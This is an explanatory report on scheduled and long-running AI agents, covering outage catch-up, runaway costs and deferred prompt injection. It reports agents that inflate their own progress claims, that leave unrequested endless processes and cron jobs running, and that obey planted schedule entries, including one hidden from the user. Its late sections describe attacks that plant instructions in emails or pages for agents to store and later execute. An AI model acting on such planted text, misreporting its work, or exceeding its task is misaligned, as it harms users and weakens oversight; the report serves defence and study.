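
| Policy | After the six-hour outage | Work it suits | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skip | The watch resumes at the next regular time | A morning briefing that nobody wants at noon | A one-shot reminder disappears |
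| Run once late | One check stands in for 36 | Checks of a current state, such as a release page or an inbox | The one run has to cover the whole gap |
| Run all | 36 checks run together or in sequence | Jobs in which each run handles its own period | A burst of cost and load during recovery |

A single late run is right for the release watch, because all 36 late checks would read the same page on Thursday morning. Other jobs need every run. In an example from Cadence, another workflow engine, each run of a data pipeline processes the previous hour's events. If the pipeline misses three runs, three hours of data remain unprocessed until somebody makes up those runs.

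By default, Hermes and Think both run a recurring job once after an outage. Hermes also logs the runs it skipped, so the operator can see, for example, that a monitoring job did not run for six hours. The operator can change the policy for a single job, for example to skip a stale briefing. Hermes drops a one-shot job, such as a reminder, if it is more than two minutes late. If a user sets a reminder for 17:00 and their laptop is restarting from 16:58 to 17:03, they get no reminder unless catch-up is switched on for that job.

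By contrast, Temporal's *Schedule* describes a default "catchup window" of one year, within which late runs can still start. All 36 checks would qualify, but by default Temporal skips any that come due while an earlier one is still running, which may be most of them. A developer can shorten the window to as little as ten seconds, which in effect skips missed runs, or order a backfill that runs everything scheduled in a chosen period. Temporal's *Troubleshoot missed Schedule Actions* recommends an alert whenever the engine drops a run for being too late.

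### What has changed by the time the agent wakes

If a run waits three weeks, its code may change before it resumes. Replay can detect some of these changes. If the new code adds a step before the email, its actions no longer match the log, and Temporal stops the workflow with an error. Subtler changes can go undetected. AWS's *Best practices for Lambda durable functions* warns that renaming a step or altering what it does can prevent a waiting execution from resuming or make it produce incorrect results.

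The usual remedy is to pin each execution to the code version it started with, which means keeping old code deployed until every execution pinned to it has finished. Temporal acknowledges in *Announcing GA for Worker Versioning and Public Preview for Upgrade on Continue-as-New* that neither pinning nor automatic upgrades suited agents that sleep for weeks. Its newer option notifies a waiting workflow that newer code exists, so the workflow can restart on that code at a clean point. Restate points out that a delayed message avoids the problem, because the first program ends and no old version has to be kept for it. A stored prompt for a fresh session has the same advantage.

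The model may also have changed by the time a job runs. Unless the user has pinned a model, Hermes chooses one when the job fires, so a prompt written on Monday for a large model may run on Thursday on a cheaper one that the user has since selected for chat. A runtime can detect this by saving the model's name with the job and comparing it with the name of the model chosen when the job fires. If the provider has withdrawn the model, the call fails visibly, but comparing names can't detect that a provider has altered a model and kept its name.

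The stored prompt stays the same, which is a problem if the user now wants something different. Before each run, Hermes checks the job's credentials, skills and delivery address, and it reports any fault without using model tokens. This catches a missing credential, though an expired access token may show up only when the agent uses it. The check can't detect that the user lost interest in version 5.0 on Tuesday. A Hermes job tied to a project folder also loads that folder's current instruction files, so Thursday's run may combine Monday's prompt with rules that a colleague wrote on Wednesday.

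Facts can go out of date without causing an error, and replay makes this worse because it is designed to reuse saved results. When Thursday's workflow resumes on Sunday, it still has Thursday's release notes, even if the project withdrew version 5.0 on Friday. The engine can calculate how old the notes are, but it can't check whether they are still true. The developer has to add a step that fetches the page again after the wait, before the agent opens a task or buys a licence.

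### When an unwanted job survives too

Restarting a misbehaving program is the usual way to stop it, and this works when the timer is held in memory. Andy Anderson could stop the loops that kept dying on his servers this way. A restart doesn't stop a saved trigger or a half-finished workflow with a log, because both come back afterward. According to Temporal's *Timers*, Temporal's timers survive failures of both the worker and the server, and the waiting code continues as soon as both are running again.

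Pausing a schedule often doesn't stop work that has already begun. Hermes has a command that stops all scheduled runs from starting, but runs already under way continue, and Hermes catches up on overdue work when the operator lifts the pause. Pausing a schedule in Temporal likewise doesn't affect any workflow it has already started. Restoring a backup can also bring back a deleted job, for example if an operator deletes the job on Tuesday and restores Monday's job file on Wednesday. Hermes checks its records to avoid repeating an occurrence it has already completed, but that check wouldn't block the restored job's future runs.

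Stopping a durable job for good means cancelling both the stored trigger and any run in progress. An operator who only reboots the machine to stop a faulty release watcher can expect Hermes to check the saved jobs again about a minute after it starts.

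## Estimating and preventing runaway runs

A scheduler that reliably restores jobs after a crash also restores jobs that should have ended. Scheduled runs get out of control in three main ways: a recurring job continues after it is no longer needed, runs create further runs, or two agents keep waking each other. An unneeded recurring job costs about the same every week, so a deployer can calculate the bill in advance. Runs that create further runs may die out after a generation or two, or their number may double every hour. Two agents can keep waking each other without creating new triggers, so the list of scheduled jobs looks normal.

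### What a forgotten job costs

The release watcher makes 1,008 runs in a week. If each run sends the model 20,000 tokens of input (the agent's standing instructions, tool descriptions, the stored prompt and the web page), the weekly total is 20.16 million tokens, or about $81 at an assumed price of $4 per million. The model's output costs extra, and caching may reduce the bill. The 20,000 tokens must include every model call in the run. An agent that requests a page and then reads it makes at least two calls, and each one includes the instructions.

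| Release watch | Runs | Input tokens | Cost at $4 per million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every ten minutes for a week | 1,008 | 20 million | $81 |
| The same, with 120,000 tokens per run | 1,008 | 121 million | $484 |
| Every minute for a week | 10,080 | 202 million | $806 |
| Every ten minutes, forgotten for a year | 52,560 | 1,051 million | $4,205 |

An agent that resumes a long conversation can realistically send 120,000 input tokens per run. Notebookcheck describes an OpenClaw heartbeat that sent about that many at every wake-up, at roughly $0.75 each time. About 25 wake-ups in one night cost $18.75, though the agent had nothing to do. At the implied price of $6.25 per million tokens, the heartbeat's 336 weekly wake-ups would cost $252, and the release watcher's week would cost $126 instead of $81.

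A job that ran only 46 times contributed to a much larger bill. In *I accidentally burned ~$6,000 of Claude usage overnight with one command*, the Reddit user u/procrastinator_eng describes using Claude Code's /loop command to check open pull requests every 30 minutes and then forgetting about it. The loop ran for 26 hours and, together with a long analytics session the user had left open, used about $6,000. At 20,000 tokens per run and $4 per million tokens, 46 runs would have cost $3.68. The $6,000 covers both sessions, so it doesn't give a cost per run, but the number of runs alone clearly can't explain the bill. The loop stays in one session, so rereading a long conversation 46 times probably explains part of it.

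The same user had checked Anthropic's usage dashboard, but it showed only a fraction of the spending because its figures lagged by several days. The first warning was an email notifying the user that they had reached the usage limit. To notice a runaway job on the same day, a deployer therefore needs the runtime to count tokens as it uses them.

Estimating the cost beforehand also helps to tell a runaway from an expensive job. Fortune (2026) reports that an agent belonging to Maxio's chief executive cost about $1,000 over one weekend. A fault might have caused the expense, or the work might just have been expensive, and only someone who knew roughly what the weekend should have cost could tell which.

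### When each run creates more runs

Let *m* be the average number of further one-shot runs that each run creates. The first run creates *m* others on average, those create *m*² between them, and so on, so the expected total is *T* = 1 + *m* + *m*² + *m*³ + … . If *m* is below 1, this sum equals 1/(1 − *m*), because each run that the first one creates leads to an expected total of *T* runs, counting itself, so *T* = 1 + *mT*.

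The expected total is 2 runs at *m* = 0.5, 10 at 0.9 and 100 at 0.99, so when *m* is close to 1, a small error in estimating it greatly changes the expected total. Individual lineages also vary around the average. If every run has a 90 per cent chance of creating exactly one more, about one lineage in eight will exceed 20 runs.

At *m* = 1 or above, the expected total has no limit. If *m* is 2 and a new generation starts every hour, the 24th generation after the first run has 2²⁴, or 16,777,216, runs. At the release watcher's cost of 8 cents per run, that generation alone would cost $1.34 million. The provider's rate limits or an empty account would stop the growth much earlier, but would also stop every other job that uses the account.

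The release watcher's *m* depends on how often its checks of the website fail. Suppose 1 per cent of checks fail in a normal week and the agent schedules two retries after each failure. Then *m* is 0.02, and the retries add about 2 per cent to the bill. During an outage every check fails, so *m* rises to 2. A trial run in a normal week would not reveal this. If both retries run two minutes after the failure, the 24th generation starts after 48 minutes.

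Retries can pile up even if the agent schedules only one per failure, because the regular checks continue and each one that fails starts its own chain of retries. Suppose the website is down for six hours. The first failed check starts a chain of 180 retries, one every two minutes. The next regular check, ten minutes later, starts a chain of 175. By the end of the outage, 36 chains are running at once and have produced 3,330 retries, at a cost of $266, more than three times the planned cost of the whole week. Scheduling one retry after one failure was reasonable in each run, but the agent could have avoided the pile-up by checking whether a retry was already pending.

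### Counting generations

Runaway runs happened before language-model agents existed. A program on AWS Lambda, the service for short programs described earlier, can start itself by accident. In an example from AWS's *Use Lambda recursive loop detection to prevent infinite loops*, the program writes a message to a queue, the queue starts the program again, and the program writes another message. AWS warns that such a loop can cause unexpected charges and use up all the simultaneous runs an account is allowed.

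AWS (2023) introduced a default limit on these loops. AWS's software keeps a counter in a header called "Lineage" on every message and adds one each time the program sends the message on. When the count passes about 16, Lambda blocks the next run and notifies the customer. The limit at first covered only loops through Lambda itself and two messaging services. It now also covers AWS's file storage service, S3, and custom channels in its event service, EventBridge. AWS (2026) has extended the limit to all AWS commercial regions.

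An agent runtime could use the same method by storing a generation number with every trigger. A job the user sets up in a chat would be generation 0, a trigger one of its runs creates would be generation 1, and so on. The runtime would refuse triggers above some limit. This would end the release watcher's chains of retries, but it has gaps.

A generation limit restricts how long a chain of runs can get, but not how many runs each one can create. If every run creates two more, 16 generations contain 65,535 runs, which would cost $5,243 at 8 cents each. A limit of 16 suits chains in which each run creates only one successor. Where runs can branch, the limit has to be much lower, or the runtime has to count all runs in the lineage.

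A generation limit also doesn't affect a forgotten recurring job. The clock starts each of its runs, so every run belongs to generation 0, even after a year.

The count can also be lost between runs. Lambda can't detect a loop that passes through DynamoDB, an AWS database, because DynamoDB doesn't pass the counter on. Agents can trigger later runs through many similar routes. If one run adds a chore to HEARTBEAT.md, or emails another agent that answers its own mail, the next run starts with no record of what caused it.

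AWS's email about a stopped loop may take up to three and a half hours to arrive, and AWS sends at most one per program per day. A usage metric changes as soon as Lambda blocks a run, so a customer who wants a quick warning has to set an alarm on that metric.

A fixed limit also stops some chains that people want. In *Recursive Loop error stopping lambda execution*, a thread on AWS's question forum, a customer's apparently deliberate loop stopped at the 16th round. One reply suggested moving the work to Step Functions, AWS's service for multi-step workflows, and another noted that the customer could switch off loop detection. That would also remove protection against accidental loops in the same program, so AWS advises most customers to leave it on. An agent that legitimately checks something 20 times should likewise use one recurring trigger with a set end rather than a chain of 20 one-shot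 triggers.

### Agents that wake each other

Two agents can form a loop when each one's output starts the other. One development team used Claude Code Review, an automated reviewer, which it set to run whenever anyone uploaded new code. A second agent read the review comments, fixed the code and uploaded the result, so every fix triggered another review. According to YouMind's *I Accidentally Spent 1.5 Million Yen on Claude*, a translation of the team's own account, the loop cost over $10,000 in about a day.

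Two standing triggers were enough to cause this loop. Neither program was faulty or had to create a trigger. The arithmetic is the same as for branching, except that *m* is the average number of reviews per upload multiplied by the average number of new uploads per review. If every upload starts one review and nine reviews in ten lead to a new upload, *m* is 0.9 and an upload leads to ten reviews on average. If the reviewer always finds something to comment on, *m* is 1 and the exchange doesn't end on its own. A reviewer instructed to look for improvements may well find one every time.

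The team noticed the problem only when its spending approached the organisation's $10,000 limit. It concluded that this limit was far too high for a final safeguard, and that a person should have confirmed each round of fixes.

Some larger figures are less well supported. Rapid Flow Automation's *The $47,000 AI Agent Mistake Nobody Saw Coming* retells a 2025 account by an engineer, Teja Kusireddy, in which two agents asked each other questions for 11 days. freeCodeCamp describes what seems to be the same incident, but with four agents. It also mentions a Claude Code loop in July 2025 that cost between $16,000 and $50,000 in five hours, a range too wide to be very useful for budgeting.

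Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026), in *Agents of Chaos*, tried to produce such loops. They ran OpenClaw agents on isolated virtual machines, each with its own storage, email account and unrestricted command-line access. The agents talked to people and to each other on Discord, a chat service. Over two weeks, twenty AI researchers tried to make the agents misbehave. The aim was to find out which failures were possible, so the results don't show how common they are.

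A false alarm prompted the looping test. Two agents seemed to be answering each other endlessly, and their owner panicked and shut one down. It later turned out that a person had been prompting them every few messages. The researchers then tried four times to create a real loop with two agents, Ash and Flux, both running the open-weight model Kimi K2.5. Each time, someone who didn't own the agents gave the instructions.

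Two of the attempts ended without anyone stepping in. In one, Ash was asked to keep checking for changed files until nothing had changed. It checked at growing intervals for about three minutes and stopped. In the other, Ash and Flux were discussing their projects when Flux mistook its own earlier messages for those of a second Flux and began posting its source code to compare with the other's. It realized its mistake after about six minutes and ended the conversation.

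The other two left something running. The researchers asked Ash to write the time of its last check into a file and to watch that same file for staleness, so that every check would change the file being checked. Ash wrote two small command-line programs that looped endlessly, one to update the file and one to watch it, then started both and announced "Setup Complete!" When the user asked what would happen with ten such files, Ash correctly listed wasted resources and processes that would be hard to stop later. It then offered to build a more scalable version and left the original two programs running.

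In the last attempt, the researchers told each agent to answer every message from the other with its thoughts and a follow-up question. The exchange went on for at least nine days. Without being asked, the agents designed a protocol for coordinating their work, and Flux created a cron job with no end date to check for new messages from Ash.

All this used about 60,000 tokens, as many as the input of three release checks, or 24 cents at $4 per million. The cost was higher if that figure leaves out the instructions and history that the agents reread before each reply, but it was still small, so a spending alarm would probably never have gone off. The problem was the instruction to answer every message with a question, which has no end point. Neither agent pointed this out or proposed a place to stop. The two command-line loops needed no model calls and ran outside OpenClaw's scheduler, so neither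 a token budget nor a list of scheduled jobs would have revealed them.

Shapira and colleagues write that all four attempts used more computing than the task warranted. That seems doubtful for the first, in which the agent sensibly stopped after three minutes. They found that the agents rarely used heartbeats or cron jobs to pursue goals on their own, even after an update fixed bugs that kept scheduled jobs from firing. The lasting processes came from people's vague requests, which the agents turned into permanent arrangements.

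### When the agent judges its own progress

Deployers often let the agent decide when a job is finished. That is reasonable for the release watch, because version 5.0 is either out or not. It is much less reliable for jobs such as "keep improving the sign-up page", where the agent can always find another change to make.

Park and Choi (2026), in *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?*, tested how well an agent can judge such work. The agent edited a small website to increase sign-ups, and a simulator counted how many of a fixed group of artificial visitors signed up. The simulator ran on a separate network that the agent couldn't reach. Each series had six cycles, and in each cycle the agent proposed a change and an evaluator accepted or rejected it. The researchers compared three evaluators, with three series for each:

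- the agent's own claim that the change was an improvement;
- a stronger model that read the files and the changes but couldn't see the sign-up count;
- the measured change in sign-ups.

The agent claimed an improvement in all 54 cycles, but in 56 per cent of them sign-ups stayed flat or fell. In one series, the agent began with changes that clearly helped, such as removing steps from the form, and sign-ups rose from 33 to 104. It then added customer testimonials and similar features that marketing advice recommends, describing each as an improvement, but sign-ups fell to 91.

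The stronger model did somewhat better, but it still accepted 40 per cent of the changes that didn't help and rejected 38 per cent of the ones that did. It could judge whether a change was plausible, but couldn't predict how the visitors would respond. On a second task, where success meant meeting a written list of requirements for the page, the same model made no such errors. The agent's own verdict was still useless, because the agent claimed success without checking the list.

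The 56 per cent figure depends on how Park and Choi set up their simulator, and nine series are a small pilot. Every series ended after six cycles whatever the agent did, so the experiment tests the agent's judgement but not its ability to stop. Their only evidence on stopping is one anonymous field case, a web service that ran an autonomous loop for six weeks. The loop judged its own cycles and counted a new analysis as success. It accepted all 57 of the cycles it evaluated, while visits, sign-ups and payments stayed at zero or flat. When the agent recognised that nothing was improving, it recorded this as a new analysis, which counted as another success, and carried on.

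A single case can't show how often this happens, but the mechanism is plausible. An agent that has to produce something to finish a cycle will produce something, and if it also grades the result, it never gets a reason to stop. Anthropic's *Loop engineering* advises users to define "done" and document how to verify it. Park and Choi's results suggest that the verification should also use information the agent doesn't write, such as a test result or a sales record.

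A deployer can stop an agent that is supposed to improve something after, say, ten cycles without measurable change. An agent that waits for an event needs an end date instead, because it normally finds no change until its last check. The ten-cycle rule would end the release watch within two hours.

None of these rules helps if one run never finishes. In *Codex got stuck in a 9-hour loop*, a user describes asking Codex for a small change. Codex stated a plan, its runtime condensed the conversation to save space, and Codex then stated much the same plan again, sometimes bringing back issues it had already dealt with. The loop used up the user's weekly allowance overnight. It was a single run with no triggers, so only a limit on run length would have stopped it.

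### Removing the scheduling tool from scheduled runs

Hermes doesn't allow scheduled runs to manage jobs, which rules out branching. *m* is 0 for new jobs, so the operator doesn't have to estimate how many retries an outage might cause.

The ban also blocks useful work. Nous Research now lets operators lift it with a setting, `allow_agent_scheduling`, and describes what this makes possible. A scheduled run can set a one-shot reminder, for instance to check after three days whether the user has answered an email. A job can change how often it runs, so the release watcher could run less often at weekends. A housekeeping job can go through the whole list, correct outdated entries and delete unneeded ones.

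Lifting the ban also lets a recurring job report what it was watching for and then delete itself. Under the default setting, the release watcher can announce version 5.0 but can't cancel its own job. Unless the user set an end when creating the job, the checks continue until somebody removes it. The ban guards against chains of runs but makes forgotten jobs more likely, and for the release watcher a forgotten job is probably the greater risk. OpenClaw has an option that avoids this by letting a run remove only its own job. Deleting a job can't start a chain of runs, so a runtime has little reason to restrict deletion as it does creation.

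The ban doesn't stop two existing jobs from triggering each other. For example, new feedback on a proposed code change might start a Hermes job that uploads a fix, and an automated reviewer might respond with more feedback, which starts the job again. This is the loop that cost the Japanese-speaking team $10,000, and it can happen without any run using the scheduling tool. The ban also doesn't stop an agent with command-line access from starting a background process, as Ash did.

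When an operator lifts the ban on scheduled runs creating jobs, those jobs go into the same list as the user's own, with no special ownership. Nous Research recommends prompts that tell the agent to check the list and update an existing job instead of creating a new one each time. That would prevent the 36 parallel chains of retries if the model follows the instruction in every run.

As a compromise, a runtime could enforce in code a rule that a scheduled run can create one follow-up, which can't create any more. The 15:10 check could then schedule its retry, and if the retry also failed, the next attempt would be the next regular check. Even if all 1,008 checks failed, the week would have at most 2,016 runs and cost about $161.

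## Keeping planted instructions out of schedules and memory

A cap on follow-ups limits how many runs a lineage contains, but not what goes into their prompts. The release watcher reads a web page that other people control. If strangers can comment on that page, one of them can write a sentence addressed to any agent that reads it. If the agent wrongly follows that sentence as an instruction, the attack is called prompt injection. It can work because the model receives the user's request, its standing instructions and the web page as one stretch of text. The runtime can mark where the page begins and ends, but this doesn't guarantee that the model will ignore instructions inside it.

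In the usual form of the attack, any harm happens in the run that reads the text. The deferred form adds a delay:

1. An outsider puts an instruction into a web page, email or document that the agent will read.
2. The agent reads it while doing legitimate work and, as the text asks, writes an entry into its schedule or memory.
3. The user gets the result they wanted and the session ends normally. The outsider can now delete the original text.
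4. A later run receives the entry as part of its own instructions and obeys it.

In step 4, a filter that inspects incoming pages misses the instruction because it now comes from the agent's own files, perhaps in the agent's own words. If a timer started the run, there may also be no user present to notice it.

### Scoring planting and triggering separately

*After the Attacker Leaves* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents CarryoverBench, a set of tests that measures steps 2 and 4 separately. Its 101 attack tasks cover 12 personal-assistant scenarios, such as managing email, transferring money, tracking prices and booking travel. The attacker attempts immediate harm in 35 tasks, tries to plant a scheduled entry in 30 and tries to plant a memory in 36. The attacker can put text into material the agent reads, but can't access the agent's files and does nothing further once the text is in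 place. The agents used simulated tools, so they sent no real money or email.

The agents ran on Nanobot, a small open-source runtime that works much like OpenClaw. It keeps scheduled tasks in HEARTBEAT.md and long-term notes in MEMORY.md. Fixed rules, not a model, determined whether the agent had written the planted instruction to one of these files and whether a later session had carried it out. Each planted entry was tested in five later rounds, each with a fresh agent and no chat history. In the scheduled rounds, the agent received only the standard heartbeat prompt. In the memory rounds, a user made an ordinary request in the same area as the original request.

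The counts below follow from the percentages that Xu and colleagues report.

| Model | Scheduled entries planted, of 30 | Fired in round 1 | Fired in round 5 | Memories planted, of 36 | Acted on in round 1 | Acted on in round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 1 (3.3%) | 1 | 1 | 3 (8.3%) | 3 | 3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3 (10.0%) | 3 | 3 | 8 (22.2%) | 6 | 6 |
| GLM-5 | 12 (40.0%) | 11 | 10 | 9 (25.0%) | 4 | 4 |
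| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 (60.0%) | 17 | 15 | 17 (47.2%) | 11 | 13 |
| Qwen3-235B | 28 (93.3%) | 23 | 21 | 24 (66.7%) | 16 | 15 |

The models differed widely in how often they stored a planted task, but much less in how often they carried out a stored one. Across all five models, 55 of the 62 planted scheduled entries fired in the first round and 50 in the fifth. GPT-5.4 stored only one planted task (3.3 per cent), which fired in most rounds but not in the fourth. Claude stored three, and all of them fired in every round. The evidence that planted entries usually fire therefore comes mainly from the other three models.

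In one pair of trials, GLM-5 and GPT-5.4 each sorted an inbox containing an email disguised as a colleague's routine request to add a recurring status report. GLM-5 listed the request among its action items and added the report to HEARTBEAT.md. At the next heartbeat, it sent a colleague a message containing the attacker's link, then replied HEARTBEAT_OK, a reply that OpenClaw would have hidden from the user. GPT-5.4 read the same email but did not change the file. It told the user that it would not create an automated job based on an email, and flagged the request for review.

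Scheduled attacks succeeded most often in travel booking (13 of 15 trials across the five models) and price tracking (6 of 10). The samples are small, but the pattern makes sense because a new recurring check looks unremarkable in a job that already involves watching for changes, as the release watcher's does.

Xu and colleagues write that deferred attacks generally succeed less often than immediate ones because they must get past the model twice. This holds for GPT-5.4 and Claude, but not for scheduled attacks on Qwen3 and GLM-5. On Qwen3, 57 per cent of immediate attacks and 83 per cent of scheduled ones succeeded. On GLM-5, the rates were 34 and 40 per cent. A deployer therefore can't rely on a test of immediate attacks to show how well a model will resist scheduled ones.

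### Why the planted entries kept firing

The lack of decay over five rounds is less surprising than it may seem, because in each scheduled round the same model read the same file after the same prompt, at a setting that makes its output as repeatable as possible. The agents did not clean up their own files in these rounds, but how long an entry would last on a real machine is untested, since a user might open the file or the agent might rewrite it during other work.

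Nanobot also encourages the agent to obey stored instructions. Its heartbeat prompt tells the agent to carry out each scheduled task exactly as written, without asking for confirmation. The memory file comes with a similar direction to apply saved preferences as standing instructions. An agent that carries out a planted entry is therefore following the runtime's instructions. With a more cautious prompt, the agent might carry out fewer planted entries, but it would still need to carry out the user's real tasks.

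A stronger model may not stop planted entries from firing once they are in the schedule. When Xu and colleagues switched on Qwen3's reasoning mode, which lets the model work through a problem before acting, it planted fewer scheduled entries, but those it did plant still fired almost every time. When an entry fires, the agent has little evidence to reason from, because the entry looks like any other task in the file and doesn't record the email or page that led to it.

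### A low planting rate against a better attacker

GPT-5.4's single planted entry might suggest that choosing a careful model is enough. Xu and colleagues found some support for this when they worded attacks on the travel task in eight styles, from polite to official. The planting rate ranged from about 13 per cent for the most resistant model to about 94 per cent for the least, while the best and worst wordings differed by only about 15 percentage points.

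However, eight fixed styles are a weak test of how much wording can do. Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Memory*, used one model to propose attack wordings and another to explain why they had failed, and repeated this until the wording worked well. They tested the results in documents containing instructions for an assistant to store false memories about its user. When the memories were meant to affect later actions, GPT-5.4 stored them in 3 per cent of cases with a simple attack disguised as a user review, and in 97 per cent with the refined wording. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the rate rose only from 0 to 6.5 per cent.

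These were memories, not scheduled jobs, and the assistants had different instructions and tools from those in CarryoverBench, so the 97 per cent figure doesn't apply there directly. It shows, though, that the same model can look safe against one attack and have almost no defence against another. For a deployer, a 3.3 per cent planting rate is the result for 30 particular attacks, and it doesn't mean that an outsider who keeps trying will fail.

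The release watcher also gives an outsider many tries. A comment left on the page for one day is read in 144 runs. If each reading had an independent 3.3 per cent chance of planting a job, the chance of at least one success that day would be about 99 per cent. The true figure is lower because a model that ignores a comment once will probably ignore it again. Even so, a test that shows each attack to the agent only once will understate the risk for an agent that reads the same page repeatedly.

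### Warnings written into the prompt

Xu and colleagues tried three defences on Claude, GLM-5 and Qwen3. All of them add text for the model to read.

The first was a list of principles, including a rule that changes affecting future sessions need an explicit request from the user in the current turn. With these principles, Claude went from three planted scheduled entries to none, and GLM-5 went from 12 to one. Qwen3 went from 28 to 29 and also stored more planted memories. The principles also lowered Claude's score on the legitimate tasks under attack from 87.9 to 78.6 per cent.

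The second told the agent that it could inspect, edit or delete the entries in its schedule and memory, and could decline to follow them. The researchers meant this to help when the agent later rereads what it stored. No agent changed or removed a planted entry in any of the five rounds. Planting did fall somewhat. For Qwen3, it dropped from 28 scheduled entries to 21.

For the third, the runtime wrapped both files in a label that marked their contents as untrusted, to be treated as data and not as instructions. Across the 66 scheduled and memory tasks, the number of planted entries fell from 52 to 37 for Qwen3, from 21 to 14 for GLM-5 and from 11 to 2 for Claude. The share of planted entries that fired changed little in most cases. The one clear exception was GLM-5's schedule, where it dropped from 100 to 62.5 per cent, but it varied by about as much in a rerun without the label.

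The label is also a poor fit for a schedule. HEARTBEAT.md exists to hold instructions, so an agent that treated everything in it as data would ignore the user's own tasks too. In one trial, GLM-5 did accept the label and replied that nothing needed attention, although the file contained a clear task. That was the right outcome for a planted task, but the same response to a genuine reminder would have been a silent failure.

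A separate experiment with memories had similar results. In *When Malicious Instructions Persist*, Huang, Zhang and Jia (2026) ran OpenClaw and Claude Code with models from DeepSeek and Alibaba and planted a rule about calendar events. They then put a safety reminder before and after each user prompt. On Claude Code, the reminder cut the rate at which the agent stored the rule from 83.3 to 6.7 per cent when the rule arrived in a PDF, but only from 96.7 to 84.4 per cent when it arrived as plain text. Once the rule was in Claude Code's memory, the reminder made no difference, and the agent still obeyed the rule in 96.7 per cent of later sessions. The two studies agree despite using different agents and attacks, so deployers have good reason to stop planted instructions from being saved rather than count on the agent to catch them later.

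### The partial test on Hermes

Xu and colleagues also ran the 36 memory tasks on Hermes, using four of the five models. Attacks that succeeded at both stages fell from 19 to 10 for Qwen3, from 8 to 2 for Claude, from 4 to 3 for GLM-5 and from 3 to 1 for GPT-5.4. Hermes scans stored text for suspicious patterns, but it found none in the 89 files that carried attacks. The researchers attribute the drop to the models' own caution, which they think Hermes's larger set of tools encouraged. That is possible, but they changed the whole runtime at once, so the test can't isolate the cause.

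They did not test scheduled jobs on Hermes, because it uses cron jobs instead of a heartbeat file and would have needed different attacks. Hermes's default ban on creating jobs during scheduled runs should help if the 15:20 release check reads a planted comment, because that run has no scheduling tool. The ban doesn't cover ordinary chats, so if a user asks Hermes to summarise the same page, Hermes reads the comment with the scheduling tool available.

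### What a planted job can do before it expires

Suppose an attack has a 10 per cent chance of planting a daily job, which is Claude's rate in the scheduled tasks, and the job always fires. According to Anthropic, Claude Code deletes recurring tasks seven days after they are created, so a planted job fires about seven times and each attempt leads to 0.1 × 7 = 0.7 expected firings. Without an expiry date, each attempt would lead to 0.1 × 365 = 36.5 expected firings over a year.

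The expiry date reduces the number of firings by 98 per cent, but the chance that the job fires at least once stays at 10 per cent. One firing may do all the harm the attacker wanted, such as emailing a password or a year of bank statements to a stranger, which can't be undone. It may also be able to schedule a replacement job with a new expiry date. The expiry date helps most when each firing does further damage, as when a job forwards each day's new mail.

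An expiry date also helps less with frequent jobs. A planted job that runs every ten minutes fires 1,008 times in seven days. The expected number of firings per attempt is 100.8, which is more than a daily job with no expiry date produces in a year.

### Why a schedule is riskier than a memory

A planted memory usually takes effect only when the agent receives a suitable request. Xu and colleagues planted memories and then gave fresh agents different follow-up requests. Qwen3 stored 28 of the 36 memories. It acted on 16 when the user repeated the original request and on 15 when the user rephrased it. It acted on none when the user made a different request, whether in the same area or an unrelated one. GLM-5 showed the same pattern, but with only six stored memories.

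Many assistants show the model only the memories that seem relevant to the user's request. In the main test by Pulipaka and colleagues, this selection step retrieved a poisoned memory for 90 to 98 per cent of related requests and 3 to 18 per cent of unrelated ones. An attacker who plants a false note about travel bookings may therefore wait months for the user to book a trip.

A scheduled entry can take effect without a later request from the user, because the clock starts the run and the prompt sends the agent straight to the entry. This probably explains much of the difference in the CarryoverBench table, where 89 per cent of planted scheduled entries fired in the first round but only 66 per cent of planted memories did, even though the memory rounds used requests chosen to fit the planted memories.

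The user's absence matters too. With planted memories, GLM-5 often stopped to ask the user before sending anything to an unfamiliar address, and it acted on only four of nine memories in each round. In heartbeat runs it had nobody to ask, and it carried out 11 of 12 planted tasks in the first round. Xu and colleagues link this difference to the user's absence. The numbers are small, but the explanation fits the logs they describe. Asking the user when something looks odd is a good safeguard in a chat, but it works poorly in an unattended run unless the runtime makes the run wait for an answer.

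Planted instructions can still reach the schedule through memory. A planted note can stay there unused until a request from the user leads the agent to turn it into a scheduled job.

### When the owner asks for the planted job

Some runtimes reserve scheduling for the agent's owner. *Sleeper Channels and Provenance Gates* (Maloyan and Namiot, 2026) examines an April 2026 version of OpenClaw in which the cron tool is one of three that only the owner can use. This restriction stops a stranger in a group chat from asking the agent to set up a job, but not a stranger whose request reaches the agent through the owner.

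Maloyan and Namiot describe how this could happen. An attacker emails the owner a tip about running a daily health check on their computer and includes a web address for the results. The agent saves a summary of the email, including the address, in its memory. Some days later, the owner asks the agent to set up the health check from that email. The agent finds the note and calls cron.add with the attacker's address as the destination. The owner-only rule allows this because the request came from the owner. The scheduler then sends the results of each run to the attacker.

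Security researchers call this a confused deputy, a program that has authority from one party and uses it for another by mistake. The runtime correctly identifies who requested the job but doesn't check who supplied the address. The owner wanted a health check but didn't choose where its results would go, and may never have seen the address.

OpenClaw marks outside content and adds a security warning to it, so the model has some chance of noticing planted instructions. In a small trial, Maloyan and Namiot gave a model the warning, the marked note and the owner's request. In 19 of 20 attempts, the model produced a valid job with the attacker's address, and in the other it produced an empty call. In a two-stage version of the trial, 7 of 10 attempts produced a job with the attacker's address. The trial covered one scenario and one unnamed model. The owner had also asked for exactly the job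 described in the email, so a model that creates it is hardly disobeying. A warning is a weak defence here because the model would have to separate the part of the job that the owner wanted from a detail that somebody else had added.

### Tracking where an instruction came from

Maloyan and Namiot propose a provenance gate, a runtime check that examines the sources behind an action before allowing it. Provenance here means a record of which sources contributed to a stored item or an action. The gate relies on code outside the model, so persuasive wording can't override it.

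When a message, page or file arrives, the runtime gives it a label naming the channel, the person and the device it came from. Anything the agent makes from labelled items inherits all their labels. If *L*(*x*) is the set of labels on an item *x*, and the agent derives *y* from *x*₁ to *xₙ*, then

*L*(*y*) = *L*(*x*₁) ∪ *L*(*x*₂) ∪ … ∪ *L*(*xₙ*).

Text the model writes counts as a derived item and inherits the labels of everything the model has processed in that session, so rewording doesn't remove a label. A memory that summarises an email keeps the email's label, and so does a scheduled job that uses the memory.

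The owner decides which sources to trust. Before any action with lasting or outside effects, such as sending a message, writing a file or changing the schedule, the gate collects the source labels of everything that fed into the action. It allows the action if every label is for a trusted source, or if the owner has approved that exact action. If the runtime can't determine where some input came from, the gate blocks the action.

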